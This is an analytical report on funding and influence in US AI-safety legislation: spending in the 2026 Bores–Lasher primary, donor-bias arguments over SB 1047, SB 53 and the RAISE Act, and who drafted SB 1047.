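| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action | Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million |
| Dream NYC | A very large first donation from one person | The donor worked at Anthropic |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Larsen is an investor in Anthropic |

Only the first of these involves Anthropic's own money, and Anthropic wasn't the only donor there. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from "nongovernmental organizations" before Anthropic gave anything. If so, Anthropic supplied about two-fifths of the first $50 million. The headline on Fortune's copy of their article therefore oversimplifies when it describes Anthropic itself as spending $10 million "to rescue him".

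Carson's answer leaves open who gave the other $30 million. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and a super PAC that gets money from it only has to report that the money came from Public First Action. Critics call this dark money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement, and pointed out that Leading the Future also funds a dark money group, Build American AI, though not as its main tool in elections. EA donors may have supplied a large part of the $30 million, or very little. As long as the non-profit keeps its donor list private, neither Vlasto nor Carson can show whether Vlasto's claim about the "Effective Altruist community" is true.

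Some pro-Bores groups also gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted in favour of Bores and showed signs of a connection to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Transformer reported that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign had drawn the attention of a government accountability group. In mid-July, three weeks after the primary, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The gift fits Vlasto's description of executives paying for pro-regulation politics, but it doesn't show that Amodei funded support for Bores.

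Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also ran for Congress in 2026, and critics could have used much of the same material against him. Neyman's post had described Wiener's expected candidacy as another rare opportunity for donors, only slightly less attractive than Bores's. But Wiener doesn't seem to have faced a comparable campaign. After the New York vote, Kovacevich called that race the only one in the country so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other. A local rival may still have criticized Wiener over EA or Anthropic money and gone unnoticed, since reporters covering the national spending fight paid little attention to his race.

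### How much each side spent

Reporters published at least half a dozen spending totals for the Bores race. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a news summary that uses federal election data, gives the most precise total, $27.41 million, of which $19.26 million supported Bores and $8.15 million opposed him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives the same figures in round numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) has the earliest figures. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* and The Information have the highest.

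| Published by | When | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | 19 February | $450,000 | $1.1 million |
| Nguyen | May | No total | $2.4 million |
| Brown and colleagues | 17 June | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million that Larsen had pledged | $7.6 million |
| WYSU | 22 June | Over $15 million for both sides together | |
| The New Republic | Just before the vote | $10 million; Leading the Future claimed $21 million | Over $7 million |
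| Rogelberg | 26 June | $19 million | $8 million |
| The Information | After the vote | Nearly $30 million for both sides together | |

Most of the differences come from timing and from which groups each reporter counted. Brown and colleagues wrote six days before the vote and listed Larsen's pledge separately. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported on 22 June that Larsen's super PAC had spent nearly $2 million, so much of his pledge was still unspent. WYSU's figure is a minimum and covers only groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic.

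The figures for Public First are harder to reconcile. Brown and colleagues put its spending for Bores at more than $6 million, while Citation Needed, a project that tracks election filings, gives $13.2 million for the whole network. The network may have spent heavily in the last week, or the lower figure may have been out of date when it was published. If the higher figure is right, about $6 million of the $19.26 million came from Larsen's group, Dream NYC and others.

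Leading the Future's claim of $21 million from "5 dark-money super PACs" is higher than the total reporters later found in the filings. Its statement to The New Republic gave no breakdown, so the figure may include money that groups promised but never spent. Adding Leading the Future's own $8 million gives $29 million, which could be the source of The Information's "nearly $30 million." The "dark-money" label is also partly wrong, because it was publicly known who was behind Larsen's group.

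Leading the Future had promised to spend at least $10 million against Bores, a figure he kept quoting, but it spent about $8 million. It had outspent his supporters by more than two to one in February, but by election day they had spent more than twice as much as it had. The groups that favour AI safeguards had by then put nearly $28 million into all the 2026 elections, according to Rogelberg, so more than two-thirds of their money went to this primary.

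### Lasher's charge and Bores's reply

Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly, was Bores's strongest rival. At a televised debate on 4 June, he said that Bores "only wants to tell you half the story". Lasher said Bores talked about the AI company spending millions against him, but not about Anthropic spending a million dollars to elect him or the crypto billionaire spending $3.5 million. Lasher's figure for Anthropic was, if anything, low. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. In the first, Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

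Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he can't have thought that Anthropic's support was a reason to distrust it. He was asking whether Bores would owe something to the people paying for his campaign, which voters can reasonably ask about any candidate. Someone who likes the bill could raise the same concern, so this isn't really the donor argument any more.

The same question applied to Lasher, because former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting his campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

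Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came closer to attacking the policy. He said Bores's proposed regulations were "a dream come true" for technology companies because they would give the companies too much control. On another occasion, he told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores answered at the debate that "Trump disinformation" was now coming from inside his own party. Two weeks later, Bores (2026) replied more fully in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt's 1936 speech welcoming the hatred of the rich and called Leading the Future's spending "in its way, a credential." Allies had made the same argument since the day the group named him as a target, when the Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

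The reply is partly persuasive. An industry that spends $8 million to keep one person out of the House presumably expects him to harm its interests. Voters can infer from the spending that he means what he says about regulation, but not whether his regulation is any good. Bores was judging his own position by who paid to oppose it, much as Ball and Chau had judged SB 1047 by who paid to support it.

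He also left out the money on his own side. His article lists Andreessen's firm, Brockman, Lonsdale and the search company Perplexity as funders of the campaign against him, but doesn't mention Anthropic, which partly funded groups that had by then spent more than $10 million supporting him. Lasher's phrase "half the story" was fair on this point.

In a statement to Brown and colleagues, Bores said the race was "one ideology versus another", not one company against another. Carson also called it a fight between "two philosophical movements" that both had wealthy supporters. Molly White, an independent researcher who follows technology money, told Michigan Public that the hostility "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

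Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues" and said, "We win either way." That is some evidence for Carson's own view, because a company that only wanted a member of Congress in its debt wouldn't be so relaxed about losing to someone who owed it nothing. But if Lasher was nearly as good, it's odd that Carson's network spent millions to beat him. Kovacevich's explanation is that the network wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Larsen said he got involved because of OpenAI's "threats to make examples of candidates".

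### The result and what the polls can show

Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, a margin of about 5,000 votes. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. In September, Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that Bores was still trying to get the Democratic Party to agree on a position.

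Leading the Future didn't claim credit. Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores, since he was polling in single digits before the group got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning.

Calvin's account is plausible but incomplete. Bores was little known when he entered the race, and such candidates often rise once they start campaigning. He also got $19 million of help, far more than the attacks on him cost. Part of that help was a reaction to the attacks, as Larsen said of his own spending, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the response. Bores's rival Lasher had Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement, and Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to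 win.

The polls don't settle the matter:

- An Emerson College poll in May had Lasher ahead by two points. He won by four. That change is too small to show that the "bought and sold" charge, which his rivals took up in the last weeks, moved voters.
- The Bores campaign's internal polling found that voters who had received negative information about him were more likely to support him. A campaign has every reason to release a result like that. It also doesn't separate the charge about Anthropic from the attacks over Palantir or state regulation, and voters who remember political mail may differ from those who throw it away.
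- Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people nationally about 39 issues, and AI came 29th in importance. Most voters probably weren't choosing on AI policy, though someone who doesn't care about AI might still dislike a candidate with a large corporate backer.
- A June 2025 poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. This helps to explain why Bores's rivals attacked his backers and not his law, but the poll came before anyone had made the charge.

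A pollster could get better evidence by showing the "bought and sold" advertisement to a random half of a sample and comparing the two groups' votes. Even then, the effect might be too small to detect. Bores would have won if about two percent of voters had switched from Lasher to him, and an ordinary poll of a congressional district can't measure a change that small.

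## The case made by the bills' supporters

Alex Bores answered the attacks on his backers by pointing to who had paid for the attacks. Other supporters of the three bills argued more generally that a donor's belief in a danger is not evidence against it, that many groups outside effective altruism wanted the bills, that the opponents had larger interests of their own, and that the donors had never hidden their aims.

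Several of the people who made these arguments are close to effective altruism. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student, writes a well-known blog about it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls the AI safety community "our side" and says the journalist Garrison Lovely is an effective altruist too. Sneha Revanur's group, Encode, has funding from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. A critic could distrust all four because of these ties, but readers can check most of their arguments independently.

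### Whether the donors' beliefs count against the bills

In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by EA billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt puts the donors' spending at more than $1 billion and traces much of it to Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

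Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers think there is a few percent chance that AI could cause human extinction. He said the fact that some wealthy people also take the risk seriously "isn't an argument against it." This is logically correct, but legislators often have to rely on advice they can't check, and then it can matter who chose the advisers.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is serious, and that experts warn of it 80 percent of the time if it is serious and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. In 100 such cases, the danger would be serious in 10, and an expert would warn of it in 8 of those. In the other 90, it would not be serious, but an expert would still warn of it in 18. After one warning, the chance that the danger is serious is 8 in 26, or 31 percent. More warnings raise that chance further only if the experts would have been less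 likely to give them had the danger not been serious.

| What the senator hears | Chance that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10% |
| A warning from one independent expert | 31% |
| Warnings from three independent experts | 88% |
| Warnings from three experts whom a donor hired because they already believed in the danger | 10% |

The donor's money can make the three warnings worthless as evidence, but the senator would need some reason to think the danger isn't real before putting the chance of danger below 10 percent. So Adelstein is right that the donors' beliefs don't count against the bills, and the critics are right that funding can weaken the case for them. The Center for AI Safety's staff probably fall somewhere between independent experts and hand-picked ones.

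Supporters argue that an expert's funding doesn't matter when a senator can check the expert's claim independently. For example, if an expert shows that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, another laboratory can repeat the test.

A statement can also be more believable when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Lovely wrote in The Guardian in October 2024 that more than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies had endorsed SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, so some of these people were contradicting their own employers. But worry about AI risk is one reason people join these companies, so the endorsements shouldn't be counted as 110 independent expert opinions.

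When the money came from the other side, supporters reasoned much as the critics did. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a spring 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute warned that private donations to CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, would probably come from big technology companies and could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture." The same reasoning applies to donations to policy groups.

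Weiss-Blatt could accept all of Adelstein's logic, because her claim is about how the movement grew. She calls it "top down" rather than grassroots, which would mean that concern about extinction looks more widespread than it is. Sacks went further and cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The poll can't establish that cause, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

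Adelstein answered that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the dangers that billionaires talk about. This is a good reply to Sacks, but it creates a problem for the bills' supporters, because if the public is mainly worried about jobs, its unease about AI isn't clearly a demand for rules on biological weapons.

### Who else supported the bills, and when

The bill's supporters included organizations not generally considered effective altruism (EA) groups. After the veto, the Future of Life Institute's *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* listed the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and California's labour federation among the supporters.

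The bill had a much narrower base of support at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters that spring, including the three sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. The only union body was a district council of iron workers, and the only general progressive group was Indivisible. Consumer Watchdog also praised the bill while it was still in the Senate.

| Supporter | Date | Where the bill stood |
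|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Spring 2024, as a sponsor | SB 1047, in Senate committees |
| Iron workers' council, Indivisible, Consumer Watchdog | Spring 2024 | SB 1047, in Senate committees |
| SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women, Fund Her | September 2024 | SB 1047, on Newsom's desk |
| ParentsTogether Action | 17 September 2024 | SB 1047, on Newsom's desk |
| New York parents | 12 December 2025 | RAISE Act, waiting for Hochul's signature |

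The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the September letters from SAG-AFTRA and the two women's groups. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that more than 120 actors and producers also signed a letter. By then nobody could change the text. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center's lobbying arm, more or less conceded that the wider support came late, saying the dispute "did start as an intra-tech fight" and had widened by the end.

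Economic Security California Action is the important exception, because it was an early sponsor and the bill included its own concerns. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, which put start-ups at a disadvantage. At that stage, the bill required fair and public prices for both. In May, Economic Security California Action (2024) presented CalCompute as the bill's main attraction. Alexander jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy", and says that someone apparently made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety community's. The group's involvement is better evidence of broad support than any late endorsement, because it affected the bill's contents.

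After the veto, the critic Dean Ball replied that Encode Justice had recruited the actors, that they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some even dismissed it. In the passage, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said they would support anything that "hurts AI". Alexander partly agreed, because he thought SAG-AFTRA's first letter suggested a union that was worried about copied voices and lost jobs and would back almost any bill against AI, though the actors' later letter showed more interest in existential risk. Newsom had signed separate bills on performers' digital likenesses the same month as the veto.

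Before the final votes, Ball also wrote that "almost all other relevant parties outside the Effective Altruism community" opposed the bill. He was counting researchers, investors and companies, while the bill's supporters were counting unions and women's groups. The groups Ball counted knew more about AI and also had more to lose from the bill.

EA money probably doesn't explain the unions' support, because unions get most of their money from members' dues. The actors and the labour federation also had their own reasons to want limits on AI companies. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's leader, represents unions that fear AI will replace their members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Advocacy groups such as ParentsTogether Action depend more on donations, so someone would have to check their funders one by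 one. ParentsTogether Action had at least read the bill, since its letter (2024) accurately described the safety tests, the whistleblower protections and the public computing project.

The letter for the RAISE Act is harder to judge. More than 150 New York parents signed it, nearly all by first name and initial, and some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against big technology companies, hosts the letter. The parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act as the legislature had passed it. She proposed drastic changes that same week, Sludge (2025) reported. The parents therefore wrote while the text could still change, but too late to influence the version the legislature passed in June.

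The parents also expected a lot from the act. Their letter gives a model that encourages self-harm in minors as an example of a "catastrophic failure mode" that would block a release. But the act was about mass harm, and a chatbot that endangers individual children might not have counted. The parents' anger was no doubt real, but it is weaker evidence for this particular act than for regulating AI in general. Labour groups had backed SB 53 earlier, while it was still in the legislature.

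In an interview with Qureshi (2026) on the EA Forum, Revanur described the "extremely strange bedfellows" in the fight to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, among them family-first conservatives, Nashville singers and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. She was not discussing the passage of any one bill. She openly doubted that all these people would have found each other "without some degree of active coordination". Weiss-Blatt would call that top-down, and in a sense it is, since groups with donor money did some of the organising. But the people they brought together already had grievances.

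Polls are the best evidence that support went beyond organised groups. Lovely counted six statewide polls with strong majorities for SB 1047, but sympathetic groups had commissioned or run all of them. Supporters and an opponent then agreed on the wording of another poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. Most respondents had probably never read about the bill, so the result mainly shows that they liked a fair description of it.

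### What the opponents stood to gain

Lovely's best-known example of an opponent with a financial interest is Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist. Li (2024) argued in Fortune on 6 August that SB 1047 would harm American AI. Nancy Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress from California then cited her article against the bill. Lovely pointed out that Li had not told her readers that she ran a billion-dollar AI start-up, or that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. An Andreessen Horowitz partner was also the first to publish the members' letter.

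Li hadn't kept the investment secret. *The ‘godmother of AI’ has a new startup already worth $1 billion* had named her backers in July. But many people who read her article would have taken her for a professor with no stake in the bill. Her investors had much more at stake than she did. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The company would have had to spend almost half of that on training a single model to reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

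After Newsom chose Li to help lead his expert group, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said she was sceptical that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that if leaders of start-ups had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of big technology companies, who had "the biggest seat at the table." The group's report then became the basis for SB 53, which Olle's organisation sponsored, so Li's investors were a poor guide to what her group would recommend.

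In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that her article didn't match his understanding of what the bill required and offered little by way of an alternative.

Lovely made similar points about the politicians. He wrote that Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the top three signers of the congressional letter, had received more than $4 million from the technology industry over their careers, almost $1 million of it from Google. Pelosi's husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pelosi's spokesperson said she owned no shares herself and took no part in the trades. The donations are weaker evidence than they seem. US law bars companies from giving to federal candidates, so the Google money came from its employees and its political committee, and many of those employees live in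 or near these members' districts.

Alexander used the same kind of donor argument against the bill's opponents to explain the veto. He wrote that the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, and that Newsom therefore owed him favours. Like Ball's story about housing grants, this doesn't show that the money caused the decision.

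Opponents also had more money for lobbying. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Lovely compares the estimated $144 million that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received in all of 2022 with the roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023. Much of the $144 million paid for research, and the $94 million may include lobbying on other subjects, because US disclosure forms don't divide spending by topic. Still, the industry could spend far more on lobbying than the safety groups could.

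One of Alexander's own facts makes the opponents' stake look smaller. On the day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the whole Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected it to be costly to these companies, its defeat should have lifted their shares more than the Nasdaq. Alexander took this as a sign that the bill was harmless, but if so, these companies had little to gain from defeating it. Investors in private start-ups, which have no public share prices to check, may have had more at stake.

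All this is a good answer to the charge of bias. If a grant from Open Philanthropy makes the Center's staff unreliable, then an investment from Andreessen Horowitz does the same to Li, and readers have to go back to the arguments. Critics can reply that most of the industry's interests were easy to see. Andreessen Horowitz opened its letter to Scott Wiener by describing itself as an AI investor with more than $35 billion in committed capital, while a non-profit with "safety" in its name can seem to have no agenda. That defence doesn't cover Li's article. On the other side, Dan Hendrycks had given up his shares in Gray Swan when critics objected to them. (They were worth far less than $20 million. That figure, a footnote in Alexander's post explains, is for shares in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.)

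Ball complained that donors had helped decide which experts Wiener heard in 2023, when he was choosing what kind of bill to write. That could be true even if Andreessen Horowitz had paid every one of the bill's later opponents, so the counter-charge doesn't rebut it. One side's money could have shaped the bill even if the other side's money later killed it.

Revanur's own view of political spending supports Ball's argument. She told Qureshi that spending works best when the public already agrees or when "no one is paying attention", and gave the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC as an example of the latter. Few people were paying attention to AI legislation in early 2023. By her reasoning, a few million dollars in grants then could have done more than a much larger lobbying campaign a year later. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, at least, didn't enjoy his side's prominence, and said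 in December 2024 that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

### Whether the donors were open about their aims

Open Philanthropy answered Sacks in a statement to Roytburg, saying that technology had greatly improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks". It supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks". This aim is not secret, and reporters had connected the grantmaker or Moskovitz to the Center for AI Safety before the legislature's final votes on SB 1047.

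That openness matters for the senator with the hand-picked experts. He makes a mistake only if he thinks they are independent. If he knows that one donor hired all three for their beliefs, he can give their agreement less weight and look for someone who disagrees.

But the statement doesn't mention any bill or sponsor, and a donor can be open about its goals without saying how much it gave to whom. Encode gives no amounts for its funders, and Public First Action doesn't name its donors. So the supporters' claim is true of the donors' goals but only partly true of where their money went.

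Some EA donors also organised openly. On 22 October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Neyman (2025) posted *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* on the EA Forum, asking readers to support Wiener's campaign for Congress and stressing that he wasn't speaking for the movement. The appeal came too late to have funded either of Wiener's AI bills, but critics could now point to people in the movement who wanted to fund Wiener himself, not only the groups that advised him.

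### Wiener's own replies

Wiener answered the claim about influence most clearly when he said he had turned the advocacy groups down. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that they had pressed him for harsher rules, including a requirement that companies get a licence before training models above a certain size. "I rejected that," he said, because he didn't want the government deciding which models companies could train. A licence requirement would have been a much bigger burden than anything in SB 1047, so he was not passing on whatever the groups wanted.

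Wiener also questioned the industry's motives. Opponents said that Congress should regulate AI, and Wiener told Lovely that telecoms companies had said the same about his net neutrality bill while making it impossible for Congress to act. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office called the veto a setback for people who believe in "oversight of massive corporations". Someone who worked on SB 1047 told Lovely that Wiener had lost many political allies over the bill and seemed to believe that the risks were real. That person was on Wiener's side, but the claim about lost allies is credible because Conway had previously supported Wiener and opposed him on this bill.

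A critic could reply that people often ask for more than they expect to get, so a senator who refuses licensing but accepts safety tests may still have taken the whole idea from the groups that proposed both. Wiener's refusal shows that he had the final say, but it doesn't show who drafted the clauses he accepted.

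## Who wrote the bills

Brandon Gorrell claimed in Pirate Wires in July 2024 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had written SB 1047 "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said in the same article that his group had provided "technical advising" and that Senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Both accounts could be right, because a group can draft most of a bill while the senator decides what stays in it.

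Neither man's word is strong evidence. Gorrell produced no draft, email or witness, and elsewhere in the article he wrote only that the fund "helped craft" the bill. Calvin was trying to get the bill passed, so it suited him to credit Wiener. The quotation comes from a May 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*. The automatic transcript is garbled at this point, but Calvin apparently also said that the sponsors had worked on amendments to the bill's language. Pirate Wires left that out, although it would have helped Gorrell's case.

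### Sponsored bills in California

If the fund did write the bill, doing so was legal and common. Lobbyists in Sacramento may write an entire bill and then look for a legislator to introduce it, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019). The legislature's lawyers vet the text.

In the best-known count, the San Jose Mercury News found that outside groups had sponsored more than 1,800 bills in California's 2007–08 session, about 39 percent of the total. About half of them became law, compared with a fifth of the bills that legislators wrote alone, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*. Consumer Watchdog reported that the newspaper's figure for the following session was 37 percent. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), an academic study that used the legislature's bill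 analyses from 1993 to 2014, found that outside groups had sponsored 40 percent of the bills introduced and more than 60 percent of those that became law.

KCET's *Do California Lawmakers Actually Write Our Laws?* gives a lower figure, just over a quarter of about 4,800 bills in one session. Differences in disclosure may explain part of the gap. Several legislative staffers and lobbyists told KQED that the Mercury News stories were a turning point in how openly the Capitol named the groups behind bills, and a former lobbyist said legislators sometimes ask a group to keep its distance. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* (2013) reports that staff fail to flag some sponsored bills and that legislators completely rewrite others in the last days of a session. The true rate is therefore probably higher than any of these counts.

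In California's 2013–14 legislative session, the latest for which this report has a published figure, 67 percent of bills sponsored by outside groups became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills (KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*). Sponsors bring lobbyists and expertise, but they may also choose bills that were likely to pass anyway.

None of these counts gives the share of bills that industry sponsored. Lake Tahoe News says that advocacy groups, such as those for the poor, civil liberties or animal welfare, are the most frequent sponsors, though trade associations, local governments and state agencies also sponsor bills often. A non-profit with a cause and a few large donors was thus a fairly typical sponsor. Still, former legislators have complained that lobbyists have too much power over what California enacts. A critic of SB 1047 can reasonably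 make the same complaint, but it would apply to thousands of other bills too.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 started with Senator Wiener rather than with a lobbyist. Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a podcast close to effective altruism, that Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people at San Francisco get-togethers, which fits the New York Times report about "A.I. salons". Wiener then published a bill of intent and looked for organisations to help him turn it into detailed legislation. He contacted the three future sponsors, who, in Calvin's words, put "additional technical meat on the bones".

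Calvin dated the bill of intent to the middle of 2023, but it came out in September. Wiener's staff described it in some detail in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, so readers can compare the outline with the bill that followed:

| Subject | Outline as announced in September 2023 | SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Required, with plans for responding to warning signs | Required before release |
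| Liability | "Strong liability" for companies that fail to take precautions | The Attorney General could sue |
| Supervision | A body to review companies' plans and audit them | A Frontier Model Division until August, then an existing agency and a board |
| Cloud companies | Must know who their largest customers are | Must also assess whether a customer plans to train a covered model |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | CalCompute |
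| Models covered | Depends on computing power, with no figure | 10²⁶ operations, and later a cost above $100 million too |
| Shutdown capability | Not mentioned | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Included |
| Fair and public cloud prices | Not mentioned | Included at first, removed in August |

By Calvin's account, then, Wiener approached the sponsors after most of the bill's structure was already public. The outline lacked nearly everything a company's lawyer would need to know, such as which models the law covered, what a safety protocol had to contain and what counted as a critical harm. The sponsors had about five months to help add those details before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

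But the AI safety community had some influence on the outline too. Wiener's office said he had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, while developing it. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, wanted companies to have clear policies for noticing "early warning signs of dangerous capabilities" and reacting to them. The outline would have required companies to state what they would do "in response to warning signs of danger". Christiano may have suggested this, or he and Wiener may both have taken it from ideas already common among safety researchers. In either case, Dean Ball's point about whom Wiener heard from still holds, even though the sponsors arrived later.

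The outline also casts doubt on the supporters' account of where CalCompute came from. Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security California Action with the idea, but Wiener had already announced it in September 2023 and said that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either the group was advising him earlier than Calvin's account suggests, or it adopted an existing idea. The group's support for it was no doubt real, but CalCompute is weaker evidence than it first appears that this sponsor put its own ideas into the bill.

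Supporters disagreed about who deserved credit for the rest. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the bill "owes much of its specifics and support" to the three sponsors. This admission is useful because he was on their side, but he was partly guessing and only "imagined" that the Center for AI Safety had supplied technical expertise. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, describes the bill as written by Wiener and then revised in consultation with "pretty much every faction of the AI community". Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who did take part, said in the announcement of the full bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that she was pleased to see "youth input embedded" in it.

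Some of the bill's specifics came from Washington, even if its sponsors drafted the clauses. Wiener said that the bill drew heavily on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill addressed the same three dangers as the order: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that evade human control. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in the order. Calvin saw the bill as a way to legally bind AI companies to safety promises they had already made to the White House.

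The text then changed a great deal. Calvin described the process in August in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Anthropic had written that it would support the bill if Wiener made certain changes, and his office and the sponsors worked with committee staff to adopt "a good fraction" of them, some in modified form. One change was to drop the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic had objected to, though Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California's budget deficit was another reason to drop it.

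So the sponsors were still involved in August, but they weren't getting everything they wanted. The best example is that the final bill no longer had any rules on cloud prices, even though Economic Security California Action had complained to the Senate about the power of the big cloud companies.

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so a critic could fairly say that the company belonged to the same circle. But Anthropic mostly asked for a weaker bill, which worked against the donors if they wanted the strictest law they could get.

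Drafts and emails between Wiener's office and the sponsors would show who wrote which clause. Without them, Gorrell's phrase is a plausible guess about the technical parts of the first full draft. It is wrong as a description of the bill that reached Newsom, because the committees and Anthropic had changed too much of it by then, and Wiener had chosen its subject and main elements before he recruited the sponsors.

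### SB 53

Supporters of SB 53 had a better answer to the charge that donor-funded groups wrote it. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill enacted the recommendations of Governor Newsom's expert working group. In July 2025, a month after the experts published their final report, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went through the bill and matched most of its provisions to passages in the report. But most of those provisions also have a predecessor in SB 1047:

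| Provision of SB 53 in July 2025 | Recommendation that the committee cited | Already in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Openness about risks and how companies reduce them | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Disclosure of companies' own risk assessments | Partly |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Yes, for developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering dangerous conduct that breaks no law | Yes, in some form |
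| Power to update which developers the law covers | Keep thresholds easy to change | Yes, for which models it covered |
| Annual audits, which the committee added | Independent assessment of risks | Yes |
| CalCompute | None | Yes |

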